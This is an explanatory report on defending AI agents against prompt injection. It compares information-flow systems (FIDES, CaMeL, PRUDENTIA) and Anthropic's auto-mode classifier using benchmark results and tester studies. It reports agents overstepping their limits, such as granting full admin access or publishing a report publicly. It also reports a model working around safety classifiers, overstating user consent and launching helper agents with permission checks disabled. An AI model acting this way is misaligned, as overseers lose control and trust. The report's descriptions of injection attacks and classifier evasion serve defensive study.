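The result depends on the exact policy. In their benchmark tests, Costa and colleagues used a looser version of trusted action, which checked where the decision to call a tool came from but ignored the details passed to the tool. Under that version, the payroll file would have gone to the supplier, because the owner had asked the bot to send an attachment. This is essentially the flaw that DeepMind found in the dual-model pattern, and a firm could reintroduce it with one careless policy.

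### Data-dependent and data-independent tasks

The invoice request is data-independent, because the bot follows the same steps whatever the email contains. Costa and colleagues define this formally. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task if the data were d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

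If no such sequence exists, the task is data-dependent, meaning the planner needs information from the data to choose its next step. Summarising three emails and sending the summary to a colleague is data-independent, because a quarantined model can write the summary into a variable. Creating a calendar event only if one of those emails contains a meeting request is data-dependent.

FIDES can do the meeting task with a yes-or-no question. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar. An attacker can get a bogus meeting scheduled but can't make the planner do something unrelated.

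The same method could handle some of Email-Bot's overnight work. A quarantined model would sort each message into "wants a copy of an invoice", "wants a new delivery date" or "something else", and the planner would read only the category. Email-Bot could send the March invoice because the customer is allowed to read it, but it could not send the rest of the inbox. Changing a delivery date would alter the firm's records based on an outsider's message, so it would need a policy that allows the change based on a category from this list. Messages in "something else" would wait for the owner, and their number would depend on how well somebody had predicted the requests.

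Some tasks don't fit this method. If a user tells an agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, the planner has to see those instructions. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed couldn't handle tasks in which the agent must choose its actions based on what it finds. They put CaMeL among the 34 and FIDES among the other seven, though they didn't test either system.

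### What CaMeL and FIDES cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, with injections planted in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent. The benchmark counted three successes against FIDES with its policies on, but the researchers rejected all three after inspecting them. With the policies off, 21 succeeded, so hidden variables alone didn't stop every injection.

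The injections came from a fixed set, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that such a test is weak evidence of how well a filter works. It is stronger evidence of how well FIDES works, because rewording an injection doesn't change its label.

With this protection, the agent completed fewer tasks, even when nobody was attacking it. The table shows the completion rates without attacks for GPT-4o and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

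| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | Unprotected, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Unprotected, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5% | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10% | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 44% | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack messaging | 43% | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

With all 97 tasks weighted equally, completion fell from about 82 to 52 percent with GPT-4o and from about 81 to 62 percent with o1. Kolluri and colleagues similarly report a loss of up to 30 percent on this benchmark from systems such as FIDES and CaMeL. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) later measured a larger loss for CaMeL with a small model under attack.

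The losses have two causes. Some tasks failed because the policies worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is just what an attacker would want. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o handled the variables badly, confusing their names or making unnecessary calls that left the context untrusted.

A better model can fix only the second kind of failure. With o1, the loss shrank to 5.5 points in office work, where few tasks are data-dependent, but was still 40 points in banking. About four fifths of the benchmark's tasks are data-independent, so a perfect planner could complete at least that share under these policies, which is roughly the share the unprotected agents completed.

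### PRUDENTIA and the measurement of autonomy

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also work at Microsoft, think the comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair. Products such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, ask a person to approve consequential actions. Earlier studies gave the unprotected agent credit for tasks that would have needed such approvals, while giving the protected agent no human help. The researchers therefore propose measuring how much an agent can do without a person. Their first measure is the completion rate with at most k human interventions per task:

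completion rate at k = tasks completed with k or fewer interventions ÷ all tasks

At k = 0, the agent works entirely alone. With no limit on k, the measure is the ordinary completion rate. The other measure is the total number of interventions across all the tasks an agent completes.

The PRUDENTIA paper compares four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action. Basic-IFC adds labels and asks only when an action fails a policy. FIDES adds hidden variables and a quarantined model. PRUDENTIA, the paper's own system, builds on FIDES.

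FIDES gives its planner no information about the policies, so the planner can open a variable unnecessarily and have its next action blocked. PRUDENTIA gives the planner each tool's policy and the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the planner must also give its reason and list the tools it will call afterwards.

PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a source. Suppose a harmless email from outside lists ten tasks that each need a consequential action. If the agent opens the email without an endorsement, the agent's context becomes untrusted and a person has to approve all ten actions. If the person endorses the email first, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent completes the list after a single request. When the agent only needs to show the owner what an email contains, it can open the email without asking, because no consequential action follows.

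Endorsement concentrates the risk in one decision. Someone who endorses an email also makes any instruction hidden in it trusted, whereas approving ten actions separately would give them ten chances to notice a strange payment. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar one-off permission for secrecy labels, because whether the agent may reveal private data usually depends on the situation.

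The table gives results for two of the four OpenAI models they tested, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Completed with no approvals, o3-mini | Completed with unlimited approvals, o3-mini | Total approvals, o3-mini | Completed with no approvals, GPT-5 | Completed with unlimited approvals, GPT-5 | Total approvals, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
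| Basic-IFC | 35.5% | 62.5% | 32.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 percent of the tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for the basic agent. Basic-IFC, which is Basic with labels added, needed a third fewer approvals than Basic to complete the same tasks.

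With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7 percent of the tasks on its own, while the basic agent completed 72.3 percent with unlimited approvals. The basic agent would complete the same share with no supervision, so on this benchmark, a firm that let its agents run unprotected would have completed at least as many tasks by switching to PRUDENTIA.

Part of that gain may have nothing to do with security, because PRUDENTIA plans more explicitly and works from longer instructions than the basic agent. It also did better than the basic agent when both had unlimited approvals. A fairer comparison would be with an unprotected agent given the same help in planning, which the researchers didn't test. The gap between PRUDENTIA's two completion rates, 7.3 points with GPT-5, is probably a better measure of how much its policies limit an agent that works alone.

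The method also depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5 percent of tasks on its own, compared with 50.3 percent for FIDES. PRUDENTIA also uses more computing than Basic-IFC. The researchers estimated costs only for GPT-4o, at about 4 to 6 cents per task for PRUDENTIA and 0.4 to 1.1 cents for Basic-IFC. Both amounts are small, and the researchers hadn't tried to reduce PRUDENTIA's cost.

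PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent posts comments or upvotes posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contain text written by other users to divert it. The attacks diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. But every task in WASP is data-independent, since an agent can, for example, upvote a post without reading it, so the results are weak evidence of how PRUDENTIA would handle work such as Email-Bot's.

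All of these models are old. Newer ones can probably use hidden variables better, since PRUDENTIA improved so much between GPT-4o and GPT-5. They are also harder to fool even without these controls, so the controls may prevent fewer successful attacks than they did in these tests.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injections used it. This gave them a complete list of the places where an attack could appear, which no firm has.

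Labelling is harder in real products. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a public comment. If the model obeys, FIDES lets it read the file but blocks the comment, because the agent's context now contains private data.

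This works because somebody labelled the file as private. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's output as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked users whether the default should be untrusted instead. GitHub's labels mark everything in a private repository (a project's store of code and discussion) as trusted. If a company automatically copies customers' emails into a private project, as many do with Zendesk and Jira, a stranger's text would be labelled as trusted.

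Somebody also has to write the policies. The CaMeL paper lists as a limitation that users must specify and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that expecting this of ordinary users makes him "deeply nervous". To connect a new set of tools through Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels through it, and write or choose its policy. A large firm can do this for the few systems that most of its agents use, but is much less likely to do it for a tool that an employee has just connected.

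Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the tools can be trusted. In the security agencies' guidance, an attacker compromised the procurement agent by taking over one of its minor tools. Labels would not have helped if that tool had reported false ones.

Finally, the researchers assume that people reject harmful requests. They didn't run attacks against PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo. They counted it as secure because the software either blocks a forbidden action or refers it to a person, who would refuse. People may not always refuse, though someone who receives seven requests is more likely to read them than someone who receives fifty.

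Even if all of these assumptions hold, some harm is still possible. Costa and colleagues don't claim to stop an injection that changes only the wording of an answer, such as one that makes a summary praise a particular hotel. An agent can also reveal private information through its choice of actions. If it emails a supplier only when the firm's bank balance is high, a supplier who gets the email learns something about the balance.

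The trust labels also don't help when the agent misunderstands its owner. Wickham's file-deleting agent could delete the wrong file in a fully trusted context, and both policies would allow it.

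## The case for relying on robust models and automatic review

Rules about data flow don't stop an agent from deleting the wrong file in a trusted context, but a reviewer who compares the deletion with the owner's request might. Under Meta's rule, a person does this review when an agent holds all three permissions. Supporters of automatic review would use a second model instead, because they think people review badly. They also expect the agent's own model to resist nearly all injections, so the reviewer would rarely have to deal with one.

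Anthropic acted on this view in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, would start in auto mode on most plans from 14 August. Auto mode is Anthropic's version of automatic review, and the company calls the reviewing model the classifier. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps the following week. Its current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists auto mode as the usual starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan.

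Anthropic officially claims that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic went further, writing that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The evidence for the official claim is much stronger than the evidence for Shihipar's.

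### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, understanding the user's goal but going further than the user would approve. It may misjudge what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. An injection may have hijacked it. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it didn't see this in practice. Anthropic tuned the classifier on the first two, but the classifier can block a dangerous action whatever the cause.

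Each action goes through a fixed order of checks:

1. The user's own rules come first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. Actions that only read data usually go ahead without review, as do edits to files in the project folder, apart from a list of protected files.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including web requests, calls to outside services and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

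The classifier has two stages. The first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same evidence at more length and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. But on a set of 52 real overeager actions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

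The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose. Claude Code's own requests to the classifier also leave out tool results. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they can carry injected text. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to post the project's passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the command to post the passwords, which the user never requested. Unlike Willison's dual-model pattern, which keeps outsiders' text away from the model that acts, auto mode keeps it away from the model that approves the actions.

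A separate probe scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context. An attacker therefore has to evade the probe or overcome its warning, persuade the agent, and make it choose an action that looks like part of the user's task.

If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up, because the tool results are hidden from it. The problem would be worse for Email-Bot. If its owner ran it under the same design with a standing instruction to answer customers, the classifier would receive that instruction and a proposed email with the March invoice attached, but not the message that asked for the invoice, so it couldn't distinguish a customer's request from a thief's. It could block every attachment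 that the owner hadn't approved for that recipient, which is close to Claude Code's default, or it could leave the decision to the bot. Data-dependent tasks are therefore hard for this kind of review too.

### What auto mode blocks and when it asks the user

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to external addresses, running freshly downloaded code, changing live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It treats everything outside the project folder and the project's repositories as external until someone lists it as trusted.

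Anthropic's configuration guide divides these blocks into soft denials, which a specific request from the user can lift, and hard denials, which it can't. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" (overwrite the shared copy of the code and its history) authorises the force-push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. The built-in hard denial covers data theft, so a user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

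Even a hard denial is a plain-English rule that the classifier model interprets, so it is only as reliable as that model. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic tells administrators to write a separate deny rule, which ordinary software enforces before the classifier runs.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost when the software condenses a long session, as happened with Summer Yue's agent.

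When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If an unattended run has nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

Anthropic describes several cases from its own offices. An employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped both actions, neither of which involved an attacker.

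### How well people review permission prompts

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out how people respond to a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

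The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode for every command would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

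Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor record. They blocked about 5 percent of the dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, but only about 17 percent even early in a session. These results weaken the two previous positions, which both fall back on human approval. Under Meta's rule, approval is adequate supervision for an agent with all three permissions, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would refuse harmful requests. Asking for approval less often, as PRUDENTIA does, should help, but the study suggests it won't help enough if the requests look like routine permission prompts.

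The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a careless click had no consequences for them. Someone responsible for a live customer database would probably read more carefully. People also seem to pay more attention to larger questions. When Claude asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39 percent of the time, although some of those rejections must come from people who just want a different plan. A firm that needs human approval might do better to ask once about a plan or a payment than about every command.

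Anthropic recommends auto mode over approving actions out of habit and over running with no checks, which is how a quarter of interactive sessions began. But its engineers wrote that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Harm in flagged sessions

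From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4 percent under auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

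This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems had flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have appeared in at least 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would have disappeared. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates. But auto mode lets an agent work longer without stopping, so its sessions may contain more actions that could go wrong, which would make its lower figure more impressive.

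### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run a prompt injection test. The firm wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

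A result of zero limits how high the true success rate could be. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4 percent. But ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent attacks, because a model that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it again. If all ten runs of a scenario always came out the same way, the test would contain only 72 observations, and the bound would be about 4 percent. Statisticians handle the cases in between with an effective sample size:

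effective n = 720 ÷ (1 + 9ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. At ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 131 and the bound is 2.3 percent.

Older results show that the outcomes of repeated attempts are related. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within a hundred. Evidently, some attacks got through early while others kept failing however often the attacker repeated them.

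The 4 percent bound is the highest rate that fits the data, so the real rate could be far lower. At that rate, an attacker who kept trying different attacks of the same kind would have an even chance of success after about 17 attempts, which is very few for a mailbox that anyone can write to. As with the 6,000 emails to Opus 4.6, the bound covers only attacks like those in the test.

Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the newer models. Without auto mode, the newer models resisted almost all of the attacks, which succeeded at an average rate of 0.09 percent. If that average covers the same three models at 720 attempts each, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. Auto mode could hardly improve on this, so the test is good evidence that the models resist this set of attacks but provides very little evidence about the classifier.

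The same test shows more clearly what review can add to a weaker model. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with full access and no reviewer, succeeded 19.03 percent of the time. With Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, the rate was 5.83 percent, about two thirds lower. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these figures.

### Attack success rates on current models

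Other tests confirm that models have improved quickly. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's May 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8, in which attacks on the browser agent succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Two months later, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's broader test, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 called the model the company's most robust yet on an external injection benchmark.

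*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) also reports a zero, for an even newer model. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, never took or proposed an unauthorised action in 288 episodes drawn from 24 tasks. The upper bound on the true rate is about 1 percent if the episodes are independent and about 12 percent if only the tasks are.

The newest models do much worse on *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, the security firm that found the file leak in Claude Cowork. The firm planted attacks in realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It modelled the attacks on ones its researchers had found in real products, and the attacker's goals included data theft and ransomware. The table shows some of the results.

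| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 is therefore around 0.1 percent or less in one test and 10 percent in another. Several differences could explain this. The tasks were different, and PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort, whereas Trajectory Labs ran the Claude models at high effort. Probably the most important difference is that PromptArmor set out to build attacks that work on the newest models, and it advertises its high success rates. It sells security services and benefits from alarming numbers, just as Anthropic benefits from reassuring ones.

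FrontierBreach compares models, so it doesn't show how many of these attacks auto mode would have stopped. Its margins of error may also be too narrow. They are about what 200 independent trials would give, but PromptArmor's notes seem to indicate that it ran each case five times, which would mean only about 40 separate cases. Even so, a firm shouldn't assume that attacks built to beat current models will almost never succeed against a current model. The choice of model also matters, since the attack success rates in the table range from 2.4 to 91.4 percent.

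### Requests with unclear limits

The dangerous commands in the tester study were obvious. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on harder cases in April. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but didn't specify which items to change, how much damage was acceptable or how risky the job was. In working on these requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something.

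Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the actions it should have blocked. One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip review. When the agent lacked the usual command for a cleanup job, it often edited the underlying records directly and got the same result. Of the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

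Ji and colleagues point out that these figures come from deliberately difficult requests and don't contradict Anthropic's lower miss rate. People might do no better on them, given how many obvious dangers the paid testers approved. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. But most edits inside the project folder still skip review. Anthropic's reason is that programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that records every change. That works for source code but offers less protection when the file controls a live system, because the damage may happen before anybody inspects the change.

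The results also fit Anthropic's account of the classifier's early misses. In most of the cases its engineers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history.

*Ajar* (2026) also shows how much depends on the user's words. The researchers made the agent propose particular tool calls inside Claude Code and recorded auto mode's decisions. When they put the instruction in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call they tried. This is mostly how it should work, since the user is in charge. But someone who pastes a stranger's text into the chat may give that text the user's authority, and the classifier has little basis for distinguishing it from the user's own words.

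In rare cases, the agent works against the review. While monitoring internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, Anthropic found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. This behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. At that frequency, it would add little to most firms' risk, but it shows why Anthropic doesn't let the classifier read the agent's explanations.

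### Attackers who adapt

The two layers should be safer together than either is alone. An attack succeeds only if the agent follows it and the classifier then allows the action:

success rate = P(agent follows the attack) × P(classifier allows the action, given that the agent followed it)

If the agent follows 10 percent of attacks, as Opus 5 did on FrontierBreach, and the classifier misses 7 percent of the resulting actions, then seven in every thousand attacks succeed. The 7 percent comes from tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent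 of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

The 0.7 percent figure is only illustrative, because its two parts come from unrelated tests. It would also be too low for a skilled attacker. Someone who knows how auto mode works will try to choose an action that looks like an ordinary step in the user's task, and such an action is more likely to get past both the agent and the classifier.

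Many earlier defences failed once attackers adapted to them, including the 12 that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025. For two of these, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1 percent on a fixed set of attacks to more than 95 percent once the attacks were adapted. Those two relied on prompt wording, a much weaker defence than auto mode's combination of a trained model, a probe and a classifier that never reads the injected text. But the published tests of auto mode mostly resemble the fixed set of attacks. Apollo's second round used new attacks, but Anthropic reports no test in which an attacker kept revising an attack against the current models and the classifier together. Nicholas Carlini, who helped lead the 2025 study, also contributed to Anthropic's announcement, so the company knows about the problem.

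Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he objects that it still allowed 11 percent of dangerous commands in the tester study. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose setup instructions look routine, because the agent would have an apparently good reason to follow them. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relayed Johann Rehberger's report of a working attack on auto mode, though the report was based on small samples.

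Both men concluded that an unattended coding agent that might attract attackers should run in a sandbox, with limited network access and no passwords or keys within reach. This again withholds some permissions, but a firm can still use automatic review. In Claude Code, the sandbox limits what a command can reach, and the classifier decides whether the command runs. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default. The agent has to name the sites a command needs, and if the classifier approves, Claude Code opens them for that command only.

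## The case for accepting the risk as a business cost

Withholding a permission, labelling data and reviewing actions with a second model all leave some chance of a loss. People who would accept the risk as a business cost don't count that as a failure. Firms already live with shoplifting, bad debts and clerks who pay the wrong supplier, because preventing every such loss would cost more than the losses do. On this view, a firm should compare how much it would earn by granting each permission with how much it might lose.

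Firms also lose something when they refuse an agent, though the loss won't appear in any incident report. A firm that stops Email-Bot from sending, for example, loses the overnight replies every night, whether or not anyone attacks.

### The precedent of card fraud

In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, McKenzie makes this argument about card payments. Thieves using stolen card details cost the world roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year. An online shop could prevent nearly all of its share by requiring a handshake before each first order, because international gangs live too far away, but so do most customers. Real shops use milder checks, such as asking for a billing address or phoning the buyer about a suspicious order, and each check drives away some honest customers. A shop should therefore add checks only until the next one would cost more in lost sales than it saved in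 fraud. McKenzie compares a fraud director who aims for zero fraud to a marketing director who aims to spend nothing on marketing.

How much fraud a business should accept depends on what the thief gets. A streaming service with margins above 90 percent loses little when somebody watches on a stolen card, so it can accept far more fraud than a shop selling Apple hardware. The shop may hold every first order until an employee has spoken to the buyer. By the same reasoning, a software company might let an agent give a free month to anyone with a plausible complaint, but a jeweller shouldn't let an agent send out replacement rings.

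Firms have had some reason to treat hacking the same way. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) summarised research by Sasha Romanosky, who put the cost of a cyber incident at about 0.4 percent of a firm's revenue, compared with an estimated 5 percent lost to fraud. The typical incident cost less than $200,000, about as much as the firm spent on IT security in a year. Schneier, in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, concluded that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. These figures help explain why firms accept the risk, but they are ten years old and come from ordinary breaches, so they are a weaker guide to what a hijacked agent would cost.

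### What executives say

Surveys suggest that many executives hold some version of this view. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core* reports on a July 2025 survey of 603 people involved in their organisations' technology decisions. Seventy-two percent agreed that their organisation believes the benefits of agents outweigh the risks to the business. But only 6 percent said their organisation fully trusted agents to run core processes from start to finish, such as from finding a supplier to making the final payment. Another 43 percent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 percent only with supervised or non-core work.

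The 72 percent and 6 percent figures are compatible. A firm can expect agents to be worthwhile overall and still keep them away from the payroll, roughly as it would if it weighed each permission separately. Among the organisations that rated themselves most ready for agents, 47 percent strongly agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 11 percent of the least ready. Preparation may have lowered the risk, or enthusiasts may rate their own preparations highly.

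Lichtenberg (2025), in *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*, names Workato and Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the sponsors. Workato sells software that connects agents to business systems, and AWS sells the computing that agents run on. Both gain if executives want agents but don't yet trust them. In a statement at the front of the report, Workato offers "trusted orchestration", its own line of business, as the remedy. The survey covered only members of the Harvard Business Review audience whose organisations had at least considered using agents.

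A more recent survey, Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), sounds bolder, but its respondents committed themselves to very little. Of 200 senior leaders at large US and Canadian organisations, 98 percent said they would let agents change live systems autonomously under specific conditions. Somebody who insists on Meta's Rule of Two could have agreed, with the rule as the condition. Caylent may also benefit from the result, because it builds systems on AWS and is a partner of both AWS and Anthropic, so firms might well hire it to create those conditions.

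Caylent asked what an agent should do when a live system fails. Only 8.5 percent of respondents wanted it to handle everything and have people review the incident afterwards, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight* (2026), while 30.5 percent wanted it to raise the alarm and let a person decide on the repair. Millares (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*, quotes Caylent's report as saying that wider use requires rollback and "blast radius controls", which limit how much damage one failure can do.

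Results like these depend heavily on the wording of the question. OutSystems' *The state of AI development 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,900 IT leaders by a company that sells software development tools, found that 73 percent trust autonomous agents to act on behalf of the enterprise, compared with the 6 percent who fully trusted them with core processes, though the samples and dates also differ. Executives evidently accept some risk from agents, within limits. Whether they are right to do so depends on the size of the losses, which these results don't measure.

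### A critic who runs agents with few restrictions

Willison (2025), one of the main critics of accepting the risk, provides better evidence of why people do. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, he described getting "enormous value" from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible. He used a setting nicknamed YOLO mode, in which Claude Code never stops to ask for permission. It felt to him like a different product, because he could leave the agent alone with a hard problem and do something else. He finished three side projects this way in 48 hours. For one of them, the agent got a new text-recognition model running on awkward hardware in 40 minutes, with three further prompts, while he had breakfast. McQuaid (2026), another developer, also finds unrestricted agents far more productive at some tasks.

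Willison told the same audience never to use YOLO mode, because of prompt injection. His solution was to run the agent in a sandbox, preferably on somebody else's computer. Most of his code is already public, so a thief would gain little by taking it, and he could accept a considerable chance of a hijack. A company with secret code and live customer data would get the same convenience from YOLO mode but could lose far more.

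### The decision rule

A firm should grant a permission when the value it adds is greater than the expected loss it adds plus the cost of the controls that go with it:

ΔV > ΔE + C

ΔV is the added value, ΔE is the added exposure, and C is the cost of controls, including delays and staff time. The firm has to calculate these changes starting from the permissions already granted, because the last of the three permissions adds nearly all of the theft risk.

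The firm also has to compare granting the permission with the best alternative, which may be much better than having no agent. If an agent drafts replies and an employee approves them, letting the agent send them unsupervised only saves the employee's time and speeds up service.

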